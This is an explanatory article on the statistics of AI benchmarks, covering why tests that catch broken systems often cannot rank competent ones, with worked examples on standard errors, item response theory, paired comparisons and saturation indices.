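# Evaluations that detect gross failure but cannot rank competent systems

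## What it means for a test to catch failures but not rank good systems

Developers, regulators and buyers judge AI systems largely by tests, also called evaluations or benchmarks. A test is a set of questions, tasks or prompts with a rule for marking what the system produces. Some tests measure ability, such as answering science questions or writing programs. Others check safety, for instance whether a chatbot refuses to help with a crime, or look for abilities that would be dangerous if misused. The results help people decide which system to buy, whether a new version improves on the old one, and whether to release a model.

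Many of these tests are good at exposing a system that is broken or far too weak, but poor at showing which of two good systems is better. The Mini-Mental State Examination, a short set of questions that doctors use to look for dementia, has the same property. Its maximum score is 30, and in *Brief cognitive assessment in a UK population sample*, almost a quarter of people aged 65 and over without dementia scored 29 or 30. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* explains that high-functioning people may all score near the top, so the examination has little power to tell them apart. As a result, someone who declines slightly from a high level can still score in the normal range, as *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* describes.

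### Items, scores and chance

An *item* is one question, task or prompt in a test. The *score*, in the simplest case, is the share of items that the system gets right. The system's *true success rate*, which nobody observes directly, is the share it would get right over all the items of the same sort that the test's makers might have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, calls the score "benchmark accuracy" and the true success rate "generalized accuracy". Two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions of a test but not over the wider population of similar questions.

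Chance affects a score in two ways. The test items may happen to suit one system, and most language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. The second effect can be large. The paper *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, warns that the scores from two runs of a single model may differ more than the published scores of two rival models.

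The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for items that a grader marks simply right or wrong:

standard error = √( s × (1 − s) / n )

Here *s* is the score as a fraction and *n* the number of items. If two systems' scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Statisticians conventionally treat a gap as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good systems would differ by that much in only about 5% of comparisons.

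### Three systems on a 100-item test

Suppose three systems with true success rates of 40%, 97% and 98.5% each take a 100-item test. That length is short but realistic, since HumanEval, for years a standard programming test, has 164 items. Miller's formula gives standard errors of 4.9, 1.7 and 1.2 percentage points for their scores.

The 40% system scores 57 points below the 97% system. The standard error of that difference is 5.2 points, so the gap is 11 standard errors, and chance could not plausibly hide it. The two good systems differ by 1.5 points with a standard error of 2.1, or about 0.7 standard errors. Two equally good systems could easily differ by that much by chance.

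The 1.5-point difference still matters, because the better system makes half as many errors. Over a million similar tasks, it would fail 15,000 times and its rival 30,000 times, which would matter a great deal to a hospital or bank using one of them. If each system takes the test once and their errors are independent, the better system scores higher about 68% of the time, ties about 16% of the time, and scores lower about 16% of the time.

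Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the standard error formula usually understates uncertainty, often badly, on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, like this one. For example, a system that gets all 100 items right receives a standard error of zero, although a system with a true accuracy of 97% would get them all right about one time in twenty. Better methods don't change either conclusion, because the 57-point gap remains clear under any reasonable correction and wider error bars make the 1.5-point gap more doubtful.

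A test's *ceiling* is the highest score it can give in practice. The ceiling is 100% in this example, though it can be lower where, say, the answer key contains mistakes. That leaves only three points above the 97% system, or about 1.8 standard errors, so a single run of the test could not clearly separate even a flawless system from it. The same formula gives the same result for every system with a true rate above roughly 96%.

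A test's *valid range* is the span of system quality over which differences in score reliably reflect real differences. In this example, the range ends at about 96%, and both good systems are above it. Adding items would extend the range. With about 750 items of the same difficulty, the expected gap between the two good systems would just reach 1.96 standard errors, and with about 1,500, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

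*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines *saturation* as the state in which a test's leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the ceiling. If the leaders are indistinguishable but still far below the ceiling, the paper calls this *stagnation*. The cause of stagnation may be a limitation that current models share or noise in the marking, and the test may regain its *discrimination*, its power to separate systems, when better models arrive. Both terms describe a test in relation to a particular group of systems. The 100-item test is saturated for the two good systems but would still work well on a group whose true rates ran from 40% to 80%.

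### Three uses of a score

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, makes choosing the purpose an evaluator's first step, since every later choice follows from it. Three purposes are very common.

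*Screening* means using a test only to reject systems that are clearly bad. It demands items that acceptable systems nearly always get right and bad systems often get wrong, with a pass mark somewhere between the two groups. A ceiling does no harm. Suppose the pass mark on the 100-item test is 90. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries, gives each system's chance of passing:

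| True success rate | Expected failures in 100 | Chance of scoring 90 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | less than 1 in 10²⁴ |
| 80% | 20 | 0.6% |
| 85% | 15 | 10% |
| 90% | 10 | 58% |
| 95% | 5 | 99% |
| 97% | 3 | 99.98% |
| 98.5% | 1.5 | more than 99.9999% |

A pass is overwhelming evidence against gross failure, because the 40% system would essentially never pass. But both good systems pass practically every time, so a pass is almost no evidence about which is better. If a buyer has one of the two good systems but does not know which, learning that it passed raises the probability that it is the better one from 50% to about 50.005%. The exact score helps more, but 99 right answers would still raise the probability to only about 70%.

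Screening also makes errors, as the middle rows of the table show. Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, points out that any pass-or-fail decision based on an imperfect test will misclassify some test-takers. A system with a true rate of 85% passes one time in ten, and a system with a true rate of exactly 90% fails about four times in ten. The 90% mark therefore protects strongly against a broken system but less so against one that is only somewhat below standard.

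*Ranking* means ordering systems that are all acceptable, which is much harder than catching failures. The gaps between the systems must be large compared with the standard error, and that requires enough items at about the difficulty where these systems begin to fail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that tests that are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models. Published rankings often don't meet these requirements. A re-analysis in *evalci* of one public comparison of several models found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. Researchers who rely on rankings sometimes discard saturated tests for the same reason. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of how far different tests agree on the order of models, dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely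 outscored the median one.

A reader who takes a screening result for a ranking can overrate a model. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares Indian and international models. It reports that Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scores 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 90.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Those scores would be plausible for a leading model, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of deliberately difficult questions written by experts, Sarvam-105B scores 11.2%, against 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Agarwal and Jain conclude that the high scores demonstrate competence but don't establish that the model can compete at the frontier. The leading developers in their sample no longer report MMLU or MATH-500, which is consistent with saturation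 but doesn't prove it, since a developer may leave out a result for other reasons.

*Clearing a release threshold* is a different task again. A release threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. The task is to decide whether a system, taken alone, is on the right side of that threshold. A test score can be used to decide this only if the test is precise near the threshold and the threshold corresponds to something that matters outside the test.

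Under a policy that tolerates failure on at most 2% of tasks, the 98.5% system complies and the 97% system does not, but the 100-item test cannot establish this for either. A score of 97 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with true failure rates from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A test that allowed no failures would need 149 items to show, at the same confidence, that the failure rate was below 2%. The 98.5% system would pass that test only about one time in ten, even though it complies with the policy. A fair test has to be much longer, so that it can allow a few failures and still show that the rate is below 2%.

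Statistics cannot determine where to set an acceptance threshold. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which examines the accuracy requirement in the European Union's AI Act, treats that choice as a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Whoever sets the threshold must also decide whether the whole range of plausible accuracy values has to clear it or only part of that range, and whether the system has to clear it for every relevant group of people or only on average. A developer who uses a 90% pass mark as a release rule has made these decisions too, perhaps without noticing.

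### Which end of the scale is the alarm

In the example so far, as on most safety tests, a low score indicates a problem. If each of the 100 items is a request for help with something harmful, and success means refusing, then a system that refuses only 40 has an obvious defect that any sensible pass mark will catch. The systems that pass are crowded near the top of the scale, where it remains unclear how much safer one is than another.

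On a test of dangerous capability, the meaning of high and low scores reverses. If the items are steps in an attack on a computer network, and success means completing them, 40% is reassuring and 97% is alarming. Such a test can serve as a *rule-out test*, in which a poor result counts as evidence that the model lacks the capability. A low score is reassuring only if a capable model would have scored high under the same conditions, because an unsuitable prompt can also lower a score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators may underestimate abilities that a model has but does not display under default settings. Once models saturate a dangerous-capability test by reaching the top score, the developer can no longer draw reassurance from it and cannot see how far the models' abilities extend beyond it.

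The way evaluators report a result can reverse the direction again. Safety researchers often give an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts to obtain forbidden help that succeed, so lower is better. A reader who sees "3%" in a safety report has to know whether the system refused 3% of requests or 3% got past the safeguards. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), cautions that a low attack success rate with one set of prompts, or one automated judge, does not certify that a system is robust in general.

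Tests have a floor as well as a ceiling. If every item is too hard, weak and middling systems all score near the floor. That floor isn't always zero, because guessing alone yields 50% on average on two-choice questions with balanced answers.

### How quickly tests fill up

Specialists in educational measurement separated these purposes long before AI researchers had to. A criterion-referenced test is meant to show what a pupil can do, often with a pass mark, while a norm-referenced test is meant to rank the pupil against other pupils. A test of single-digit addition can serve the first purpose well and be useless for choosing among mathematics students. AI benchmarks have often started as ways to compare systems and become more like the addition test as the systems improved.

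*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2022) measured how common this was. It used results from Papers With Code, a public repository, to trace the best known score over time on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. For 654 of these, there were enough results to sort the curves by shape. They produced 1,079 curves, because some benchmarks have several measures. In 378 curves, about 35%, scores came close to their eventual maximum very early and then hardly moved. Scores grew steadily in 460 and stayed flat for a time before jumping suddenly in 241.

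Ott and colleagues consider it worse to keep using a saturated benchmark than to abandon it, because real progress no longer shows up in the score, differences become harder to establish statistically, and the remaining gains come increasingly from tuning systems to quirks of the test. But a flat curve may mean that a test has reached its ceiling, that the technology has stalled, or that researchers have lost interest, and sorting curves by shape does not show which. They also estimate that the repository held only about a third of the published record-setting results. The 35% figure is therefore better treated as a sign that early flattening was common than as a measured rate of saturation.

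Language models have since saturated tests faster than researchers can comfortably replace them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) follows the major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025 and finds that the best scores on all of them rose throughout, with one benchmark after another passing 90%. A score of 90% is only a rough sign of saturation, because a long test can still separate systems above that score and a test with a faulty answer key may stop separating them below it. Akhtar and colleagues used a saturation index that accounts for standard error and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated.

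### When a full scale means success

A test can be sound even when the best models all score near its ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call such saturation neutral in itself. If the test is valid and covers a clearly defined ability, the best models may simply have mastered the task. If a buyer needs a system that succeeds 95% of the time on tasks like those in the test, the 97% and 98.5% systems may both be good enough, and the buyer can choose between them on price or speed.

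The same pattern of scores can also arise when the systems still differ but the test can no longer measure the differences. Ulurmak and Kurban say that a benchmark in that state may still serve as a coarse filter but has become less reliable for fine ordering. Telling the two situations apart requires evidence beyond the scores, and the most direct kind is a harder test of a related ability.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierMat*, compared the official release of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with a version they had trained further on materials research. On MaScQA, which has 650 questions from a graduate entrance examination, the two versions scored 94.8% and 94.9%, a gap of less than a tenth of a standard error by Miller's formula. On FrontierMat, a set of 330 new problems about the results of real experiments, they scored 36.7% and 55.4%. Chen and colleagues built FrontierMat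 and also used it to guide the extra training, so the 18.7-point gap is not a neutral measure of the improvement. But they kept its problems out of the training data, and the adapted version also gained 8.6 and 14.0 points on two materials tests built by other groups. Both versions may well have mastered the examination, and their nearly identical scores on it did not indicate how differently they would perform on research problems.

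## Working out where on the ability scale a test measures

A harder test revealed the difference between the two versions of the materials model. An evaluator can often predict that an easier test will miss such a difference by comparing the difficulty of the test's items with the ability of the systems taking it. Evaluators can make this comparison using *item response theory*, which educational testers have long used on people. AI researchers now apply it to language models, treating each model as a test-taker.

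### The curve for one item

The theory gives every test-taker an *ability* and every item a *difficulty*, and puts both on the same scale. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a system gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − b)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. As ability rises above *b*, the chance of success rises towards 100% along an S-shaped curve, and *a* sets how steep the curve is. With *a* = 1, a system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a system three units above it succeeds 95% of the time. With *a* = 2, those figures are 88% and 99.8%.

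The scale has no natural unit. Researchers usually set the average ability of the systems in their sample to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 3 in one study does not mean the same as an ability of 3 in another. Some versions of the theory add a floor to the curve, to account for lucky guesses, and a ceiling below 100%, for items that even the best systems sometimes miss.

An item helps to locate a system's ability if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of success. That sensitivity is the slope of the curve, which equals aP(1 − P). Against it stands the randomness of a single right-or-wrong answer, whose variance is P(1 − P). Dividing the square of the slope by the variance gives the *item information*:

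information = a² × P × (1 − P)

It is greatest when P is 50% and close to zero when success or failure is almost certain, because an answer that everyone could have predicted adds little. If a system's answers are independent of one another once its ability is fixed, the information from all the items simply adds up. A graph of the sum against ability is the *test information curve*, and the standard error of an estimated ability is one over the square root of its height:

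standard error = 1 / √(sum of a²P(1 − P) over all items)

### A worked example with 100 items

In a test of 100 items, all with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, each item contributes 0.25 at ability 0, so the sum is 25 and the standard error is 0.2. At ability 3, a system gets each item right 95.3% of the time, so each item contributes only 0.045 and the standard error rises to about 0.47. At ability 5, the standard error is about 1.23. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding ten items with *b* = 5.

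| Ability | Expected score on the 100 items | Standard error, 100 items | Standard error, ten hard items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.23 | 0.56 |

The ten hard items cut the standard error at ability 5 by more than half. The makers would have to write about 376 items of the original difficulty to get the same improvement. On the original test, systems at abilities 3 and 5 are only 1.5 standard errors apart, which is too close to separate them. Adding the ten hard items widens the gap to 2.8 standard errors.

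*On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) treats this as a design principle: test makers can raise a particular part of the information curve by choosing the difficulty of the items. It also points out that items with higher discrimination give more information at their own difficulty but lose it faster on either side. Such items therefore make a test less precise for systems well above their difficulty. If all 100 items had *a* = 2, the standard error at ability 0 would halve to 0.1, but at ability 3 it would more than double, to about 1.0.

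An evaluator can also use the curve to work out the test's valid range. Separating systems one unit apart requires each standard error to be below about 0.36. The 100-item test achieves this only for abilities between about −2.4 and 2.4, or expected scores of 8% to 92%. The 92% limit is stricter than the 96% limit calculated earlier.

Precision falls equally at both ends of the table, yet the test still catches gross failure. A system at −3 is six units, or 9 standard errors, below one at 3. A system at −5 is still 6 standard errors below the one at 3, even though the test measures the weaker system very imprecisely. A buyer could not tell from the score whether a broken system is at −4 or −5, but would reject it either way.

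The standard error formula is an approximation and becomes inaccurate at extreme abilities. A system at ability 5 has about an even chance of getting all 100 items right, and the ability that best fits a perfect score is infinite. Software usually avoids infinite estimates by assuming in advance that most abilities are near the average, which moves extreme estimates towards it.

Tests of people also measure best over a limited range of ability. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 473 adults two four-item tests of cognitive reflection, the tendency to override an intuitive answer by thinking again. People averaged 2.88 right answers on the established test, CRT2, and 1.44 on a new, harder one, bCRT. CRT2 was most informative at about one standard deviation below average ability, and bCRT at about one above. bCRT was clearly more informative than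 CRT2 only for people about one standard deviation or more above average.

Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of a test's internal consistency, was 0.53 for CRT2 and 0.55 for bCRT. These values are nearly the same, so they did not show that the two tests work best on different people.

### Where tests of language models measure

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a suite in which models write, check and repair logical proofs that a program can verify, and fitted two-parameter curves to it. One hard item (*a* = 1.53, *b* = 1.19) had an information value of 0.58 for a model at ability 1.2 but 0.07, or 88% less, for a model at −1.0, which almost always fails the item. The information curve is symmetrical, so an easy item loses as much information for a strong model equally far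 above it.

Whole tasks in the suite also differ in the range of ability over which they measure well. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare the information a task gives over a band of ability with the most its items could give if all their difficulties were at the middle of the band. A proof-checking task reached 0.93 of this maximum for middling models but only 0.21 for the weakest. A task that requires proofs in a more austere logical system reached 0.70 for strong models but gave little information about those below average. One family of very hard proof-writing problems separated the strongest models well but left 13 of the 24 models together in the lowest ability group.

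Widely used benchmarks tend to measure most precisely at ability levels below those of leading models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. The hardest items rarely exceeded 1.0 in difficulty, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Leading models have improved greatly since then, so the same items must now be even further below their ability.

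Some items give no information about any model in a comparison. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. On 1,685 items, or 8%, every generative model gave the same, usually correct, answer. Land and Bikel removed these items before fitting curves with a floor and a ceiling. They used the curves mainly to find faulty answer keys, and 95% of the 200 items that looked most suspicious were mislabelled.

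### Choosing items to suit the system

If an item's information depends on ability, it makes sense to give strong systems hard items and weak systems easy ones. Adaptive tests for people work this way. The computer gives an item, estimates the person's ability from the answers so far, picks the unused item with the most information at that ability, and repeats.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues tried this on language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). They fitted two-parameter curves to the published results of 102 models on six benchmarks. They tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 stages of its training, and compared three methods: random items scored by accuracy, random items scored by estimated ability, and adaptively chosen items scored by estimated ability. They judged the methods partly by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another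 benchmark of the same skill.

| | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rank, 10 items | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Average error in predicted rank, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between training stages, 10 items | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation between training stages, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

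With 500 items, choosing them adaptively hardly improved the predicted ranks but halved the fluctuation. It also delayed saturation. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, showed no upward trend, while its estimated ability on adaptively chosen items kept rising.

Hofmann and colleagues also show how to decide when a test is long enough. They stopped testing once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. For one model, that took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

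However, adaptive choice cannot supply hard items that the benchmark lacks. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all items that none of the models used to fit the curves could solve receive the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all of those models will quickly reach these items, and the fitted curves cannot provide a finer measure of its performance on them. The curves are thus least reliable for the models that a developer is about to release, and someone has to refit them as better models appear.

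Shorter adaptive tests may also reproduce a ranking without improving it. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark with 5,694 items. Six adaptively chosen items ranked ten held-out models much as the whole benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.91. Six random items reached 0.73, and by about 50 items random choice did roughly as well. But the correlation covers good and bad models together, so it could be high even if the order of the best few were mostly chance.

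Estimated abilities can also make a saturated test seem better at separating models than it is. On a set of 1,000 red-team prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues report that the estimated abilities of these 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and conclude that the method can still distinguish them. Models at opposite ends of that range do differ, but the difference is already visible in their raw scores, such as 0.957 and 0.999.

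Near the top of the score range, small differences in score correspond to large differences in estimated ability. If all 1,000 prompts had *a* = 1 and the same difficulty, a model with two unsafe replies would have an estimated ability 0.7 lower than a model with one. The standard error grows to match, so converting scores into abilities does not by itself make two neighbouring models easier to tell apart. In the earlier example, the 97% and 98.5% systems are about 0.7 standard errors apart on either scale.

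### Whether the assumptions hold

The two-parameter model assumes that one ability explains a system's success on every item, which is rarely quite true. Land and Bikel found that reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers, did better than their own average on tests of human preference and worse on factual questions. The deviations were typically 0.2 to 0.5 units, on a scale where the standard deviation of ability is 1. Deviations of that size are negligible when a broken system is six units away, but they could easily change the order of two good systems. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests for harmful help and still be vulnerable to hidden instructions.

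Ignoring clusters of related items makes a test look more precise than it is. On one ProofGrid task, a model tends to solve or fail a whole family of problems together, depending on whether it can apply the right trick, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou fitted separate curves for each family. In the extreme case, if the 100 items in the worked example came in groups of ten that a system always got entirely right or entirely wrong, the test would effectively have ten items, and the standard error at ability 0 would be 0.63, not 0.2.

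Fitting the curves also takes many test-takers. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) notes that the makers of high-stakes examinations often need hundreds of responses to each item. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had to estimate two numbers per item from 24 responses. They used prior assumptions to keep the estimates stable, and warn that the discrimination estimates are especially fragile. Weatherhead and colleagues had 473 participants, but their discrimination estimate for one CRT2 item still varied widely when they resampled the participants.

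Running the same model many times does not solve this. Repeated runs can reduce the noise in one model's results but do not add a new test-taker, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. Near-copies add little either. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had answer patterns correlated at 0.8 or more.

The models must also differ in ability. Zhou and colleagues included four weak models because strong models alone would have solved most items and hidden the differences in discrimination. Including them helps to fit the curves but can mislead anyone who wants to rank the leaders. An item can have high estimated discrimination because it separates a small model from 2023 from everything newer, which is no evidence that it separates two models at the top.

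Finally, the theory assumes that an item is equally difficult for every test-taker of the same ability. An item that a model saw in training is easier for that model than its difficulty implies. People show a similar effect. Between 41% and 75% of the participants had seen each CRT2 item before, and Weatherhead and colleagues cite several studies in which people who had seen such items scored higher.

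Land and Bikel found one reward model that agreed with 78% of the answers they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Leaked items or excessive tuning to the benchmark could explain this.

Leaks do the most damage when they expose the hard items that extend a test's range. Suppose a system at ability 3 takes the 110-item test from the worked example. It would normally solve about one of the ten hard items. If it has memorised all ten answers, its estimated ability rises to about 5.3, and it ranks above a system at ability 5 that has not memorised them. A developer who relies on a few hard items to rank strong models therefore has good reason to keep them secret.

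The way an evaluator runs a test can shift results too. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards and found that estimated ability differed systematically between the two testing procedures, so curves fitted under one procedure may be misleading under another.

### What to do with results from a dozen models

Twelve models are too few to measure the difficulty of individual items well. If six of them solve an item, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar models that would solve it runs from about 25% to 75%. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reanalyses results from Zhou and colleagues' study, covering 12 models and 29,309 items, and calculates the share of items that give almost no information at different levels of ability. If each item's difficulty is treated as exactly known, the share is 20.9% for a model at the 25th percentile and 88.0%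 for the strongest model. Allowing for uncertainty about difficulty lowers the strongest model's share to 6.5%. The data strongly suggest that many items are too easy for the best model, but they don't establish which ones or how many.

His analysis also separated only 2 of the 66 pairs of models with confidence. This probably reflects the approximations in his method more than any real similarity among the models. With 29,309 items, the standard error of a raw score is at most 0.3 percentage points, and Zhou and colleagues obtained the same ranking from two separate halves of their test data. To find out whether two models differ, an evaluator would do better to compare their raw scores.

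An evaluator with so few models also should not choose items by their estimated information. In Mandujano Reyes's tests, neither of two ways of doing so was reliably better than random choice at recovering the ranking that the full set of items gives. With 200 items scored by accuracy, the standard way reached a rank correlation of 0.53, while random choice reached 0.88.

A simpler approach is to give all items the same discrimination. The number of right answers then contains all the information in the data about a model's ability, so ranking models by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by raw score. The evaluator can sort the items by how many models solve them and look at the strongest models separately. If the best four models all solve the same 95 items out of 100, only the other five items can be used to rank them, however widely scores vary across all the models.

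Better estimates of difficulty have to come from elsewhere. Hofmann and colleagues released the curves they fitted to 102 models, and an evaluator can use these if the testing procedure is the same. Some researchers predict difficulty from an item's text. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates it from the time a skilled person needs for a task.

The probability that a model assigns to the right answer also helps, because it gives more detail than right or wrong. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding the same number with only right-or-wrong results. But some developers don't provide these probabilities, and models that reason before answering don't produce them in a directly usable form.

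Items that none of the dozen models solves are worth keeping if the answer key is right. They cannot rank the current models, but they will start to separate systems once a stronger model solves some of them.

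## Checking whether the leading scores really differ

An evaluator who has the leading systems' raw scores can check directly whether a test still separates them. The systems first have to take the test under one protocol, meaning the same prompts, tools, number of attempts, reasoning effort and grader. The evaluator then divides the gap between two scores by its standard error. For independent scores *s₁* and *s₂* on *n* items each, that is

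standard error of the gap = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₂(1 − s₂)/n )

Suppose two systems score 95% and 93% on 1,000 items. The standard error of the gap is 1.06 percentage points, so the two-point gap is 1.88 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points. These results establish neither that the systems differ nor that they are equally good. A buyer who considers a difference of one point unimportant could treat the two as equal only if the whole interval lay between −1 and 1.

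Comparing several leaders at once requires a stricter standard. Five systems make ten pairs. Even if all five are equally good, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will exceed 1.96 standard errors about 29% of the time. To keep such false alarms to 5%, an evaluator should require a gap of about 2.7 standard errors between first and fifth place.

### Comparing systems item by item

The formula above assumes that the two systems' failures are unrelated. But good systems often fail on the same items, and those shared failures give no evidence of which system is better. An evaluator who has the results for each item can look only at the items that one system passed and the other failed.

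Suppose one system fails 9 of 600 items and another fails 18, which gives scores of 98.5% and 97%. Treated as independent, the scores are only 1.75 standard errors apart. But if both systems fail 7 of the same items, the first system alone fails 2 items and the second alone fails 11. If the systems were equally good, each of these 13 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur only about 2% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. If the systems shared only 3 failures, their scores would be the same but the split would be 15 to 6. Equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so this case, unlike the first, doesn't give good evidence of a difference.

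If *b* and *c* are the shares of items that only one system or only the other fails, the standard error of the gap becomes

paired standard error = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

The same quantities determine how long a test has to be. An evaluator usually wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of items needed is then roughly

items = 7.85 × (variance per item) / gap²

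The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power. The variance per item is s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂) for independent results and b + c − (b − c)² for paired results. The table applies this to three pairs of systems in which the better system makes half as many errors as the other.

| True success rates | Unrelated failures | Weaker system shares half of the better one's failures | Weaker system shares all of them |
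|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 430 items | 310 items | 150 items |
| 97% and 98.5% | 1,530 items | 1,040 items | 520 items |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,670 items | 3,130 items | 1,560 items |

Pairing can therefore shorten the test by about two-thirds, but only when the failures overlap heavily. It doesn't remove the underlying difficulty that failures become rare as systems improve. In the most favourable case for the 97% and 98.5% systems, the evaluator would expect only about eight disagreements in 520 items. McNemar's test needs at least six, all in the same direction, to reach significance, and the systems would produce that many about 79% of the time.

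The figures also assume independent items, so a test made up of families of related questions would have to be longer.

Running each system several times helps when its failures vary between runs. If a system fails 3% of the time at random on every item, averaging five runs reduces the variance of its score to a fifth. If it always fails the same 3% of items, all five runs give the same score, and the evaluator needs new items. Most systems are probably in between, and a second run will show how much the set of failed items changes.

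When a developer publishes only total scores, an outsider has to use the formula for independent results. This is usually the cautious choice, since the true standard error would be smaller if the systems fail on the same items. A gap that is significant under this formula will normally remain so after pairing, but detecting a smaller gap may require item-level data.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues built these ideas into a *saturation index* that summarises how tightly a benchmark's leaders bunch together. The index uses the scores of the best five models, *s₁* for the first and *s₅* for the fifth, and runs from 0 to 1:

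R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of that gap)

index = exp(−R²)

If the five leaders have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to its standard error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.9 or more very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and below 0.01 very low.

They compute the standard error with an "effective" number of items, n^α, in place of the actual number, *n*. With their default of α = 0.5, this is the square root of *n*, so a test with 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. They chose this because the benchmarks in their sample range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the raw counts a few very large benchmarks would have had tiny standard errors and dominated the results.

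The choice has a large effect on individual benchmarks. The next table supposes that the first and fifth models score 95% and 93%.

| Items | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index, default setting | Index, ordinary sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.97 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.89 (high) | 0.03 (low) |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 0.70 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |

With 10,000 items, the gap between the first and fifth models is six ordinary standard errors, so they clearly differ, yet the default setting still puts the benchmark in the "high" group. An evaluator who retired the benchmark because of its index would lose a test that can still distinguish those models.

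Using the ordinary sample size creates the opposite problem. With 1,000 items, the index is 0.03, which counts as low saturation, although a gap of 1.9 standard errors is no evidence that the five models differ. A gap of 1.96 standard errors gives an index of 0.02, so for nearly all benchmarks in the "low" group, the first and fifth models are statistically indistinguishable by the usual criterion. Five equally good models with independent scores would typically be about 1.6 ordinary standard errors apart from first to fifth, which gives an index of 0.08, and they would land in the "low" or "very low" group about four times in five.

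The default setting happens to correct for this on tests of moderate size and overcorrects on very large ones. For a decision about one benchmark, it is better to calculate the gap in ordinary standard errors and compare it with 2.7.

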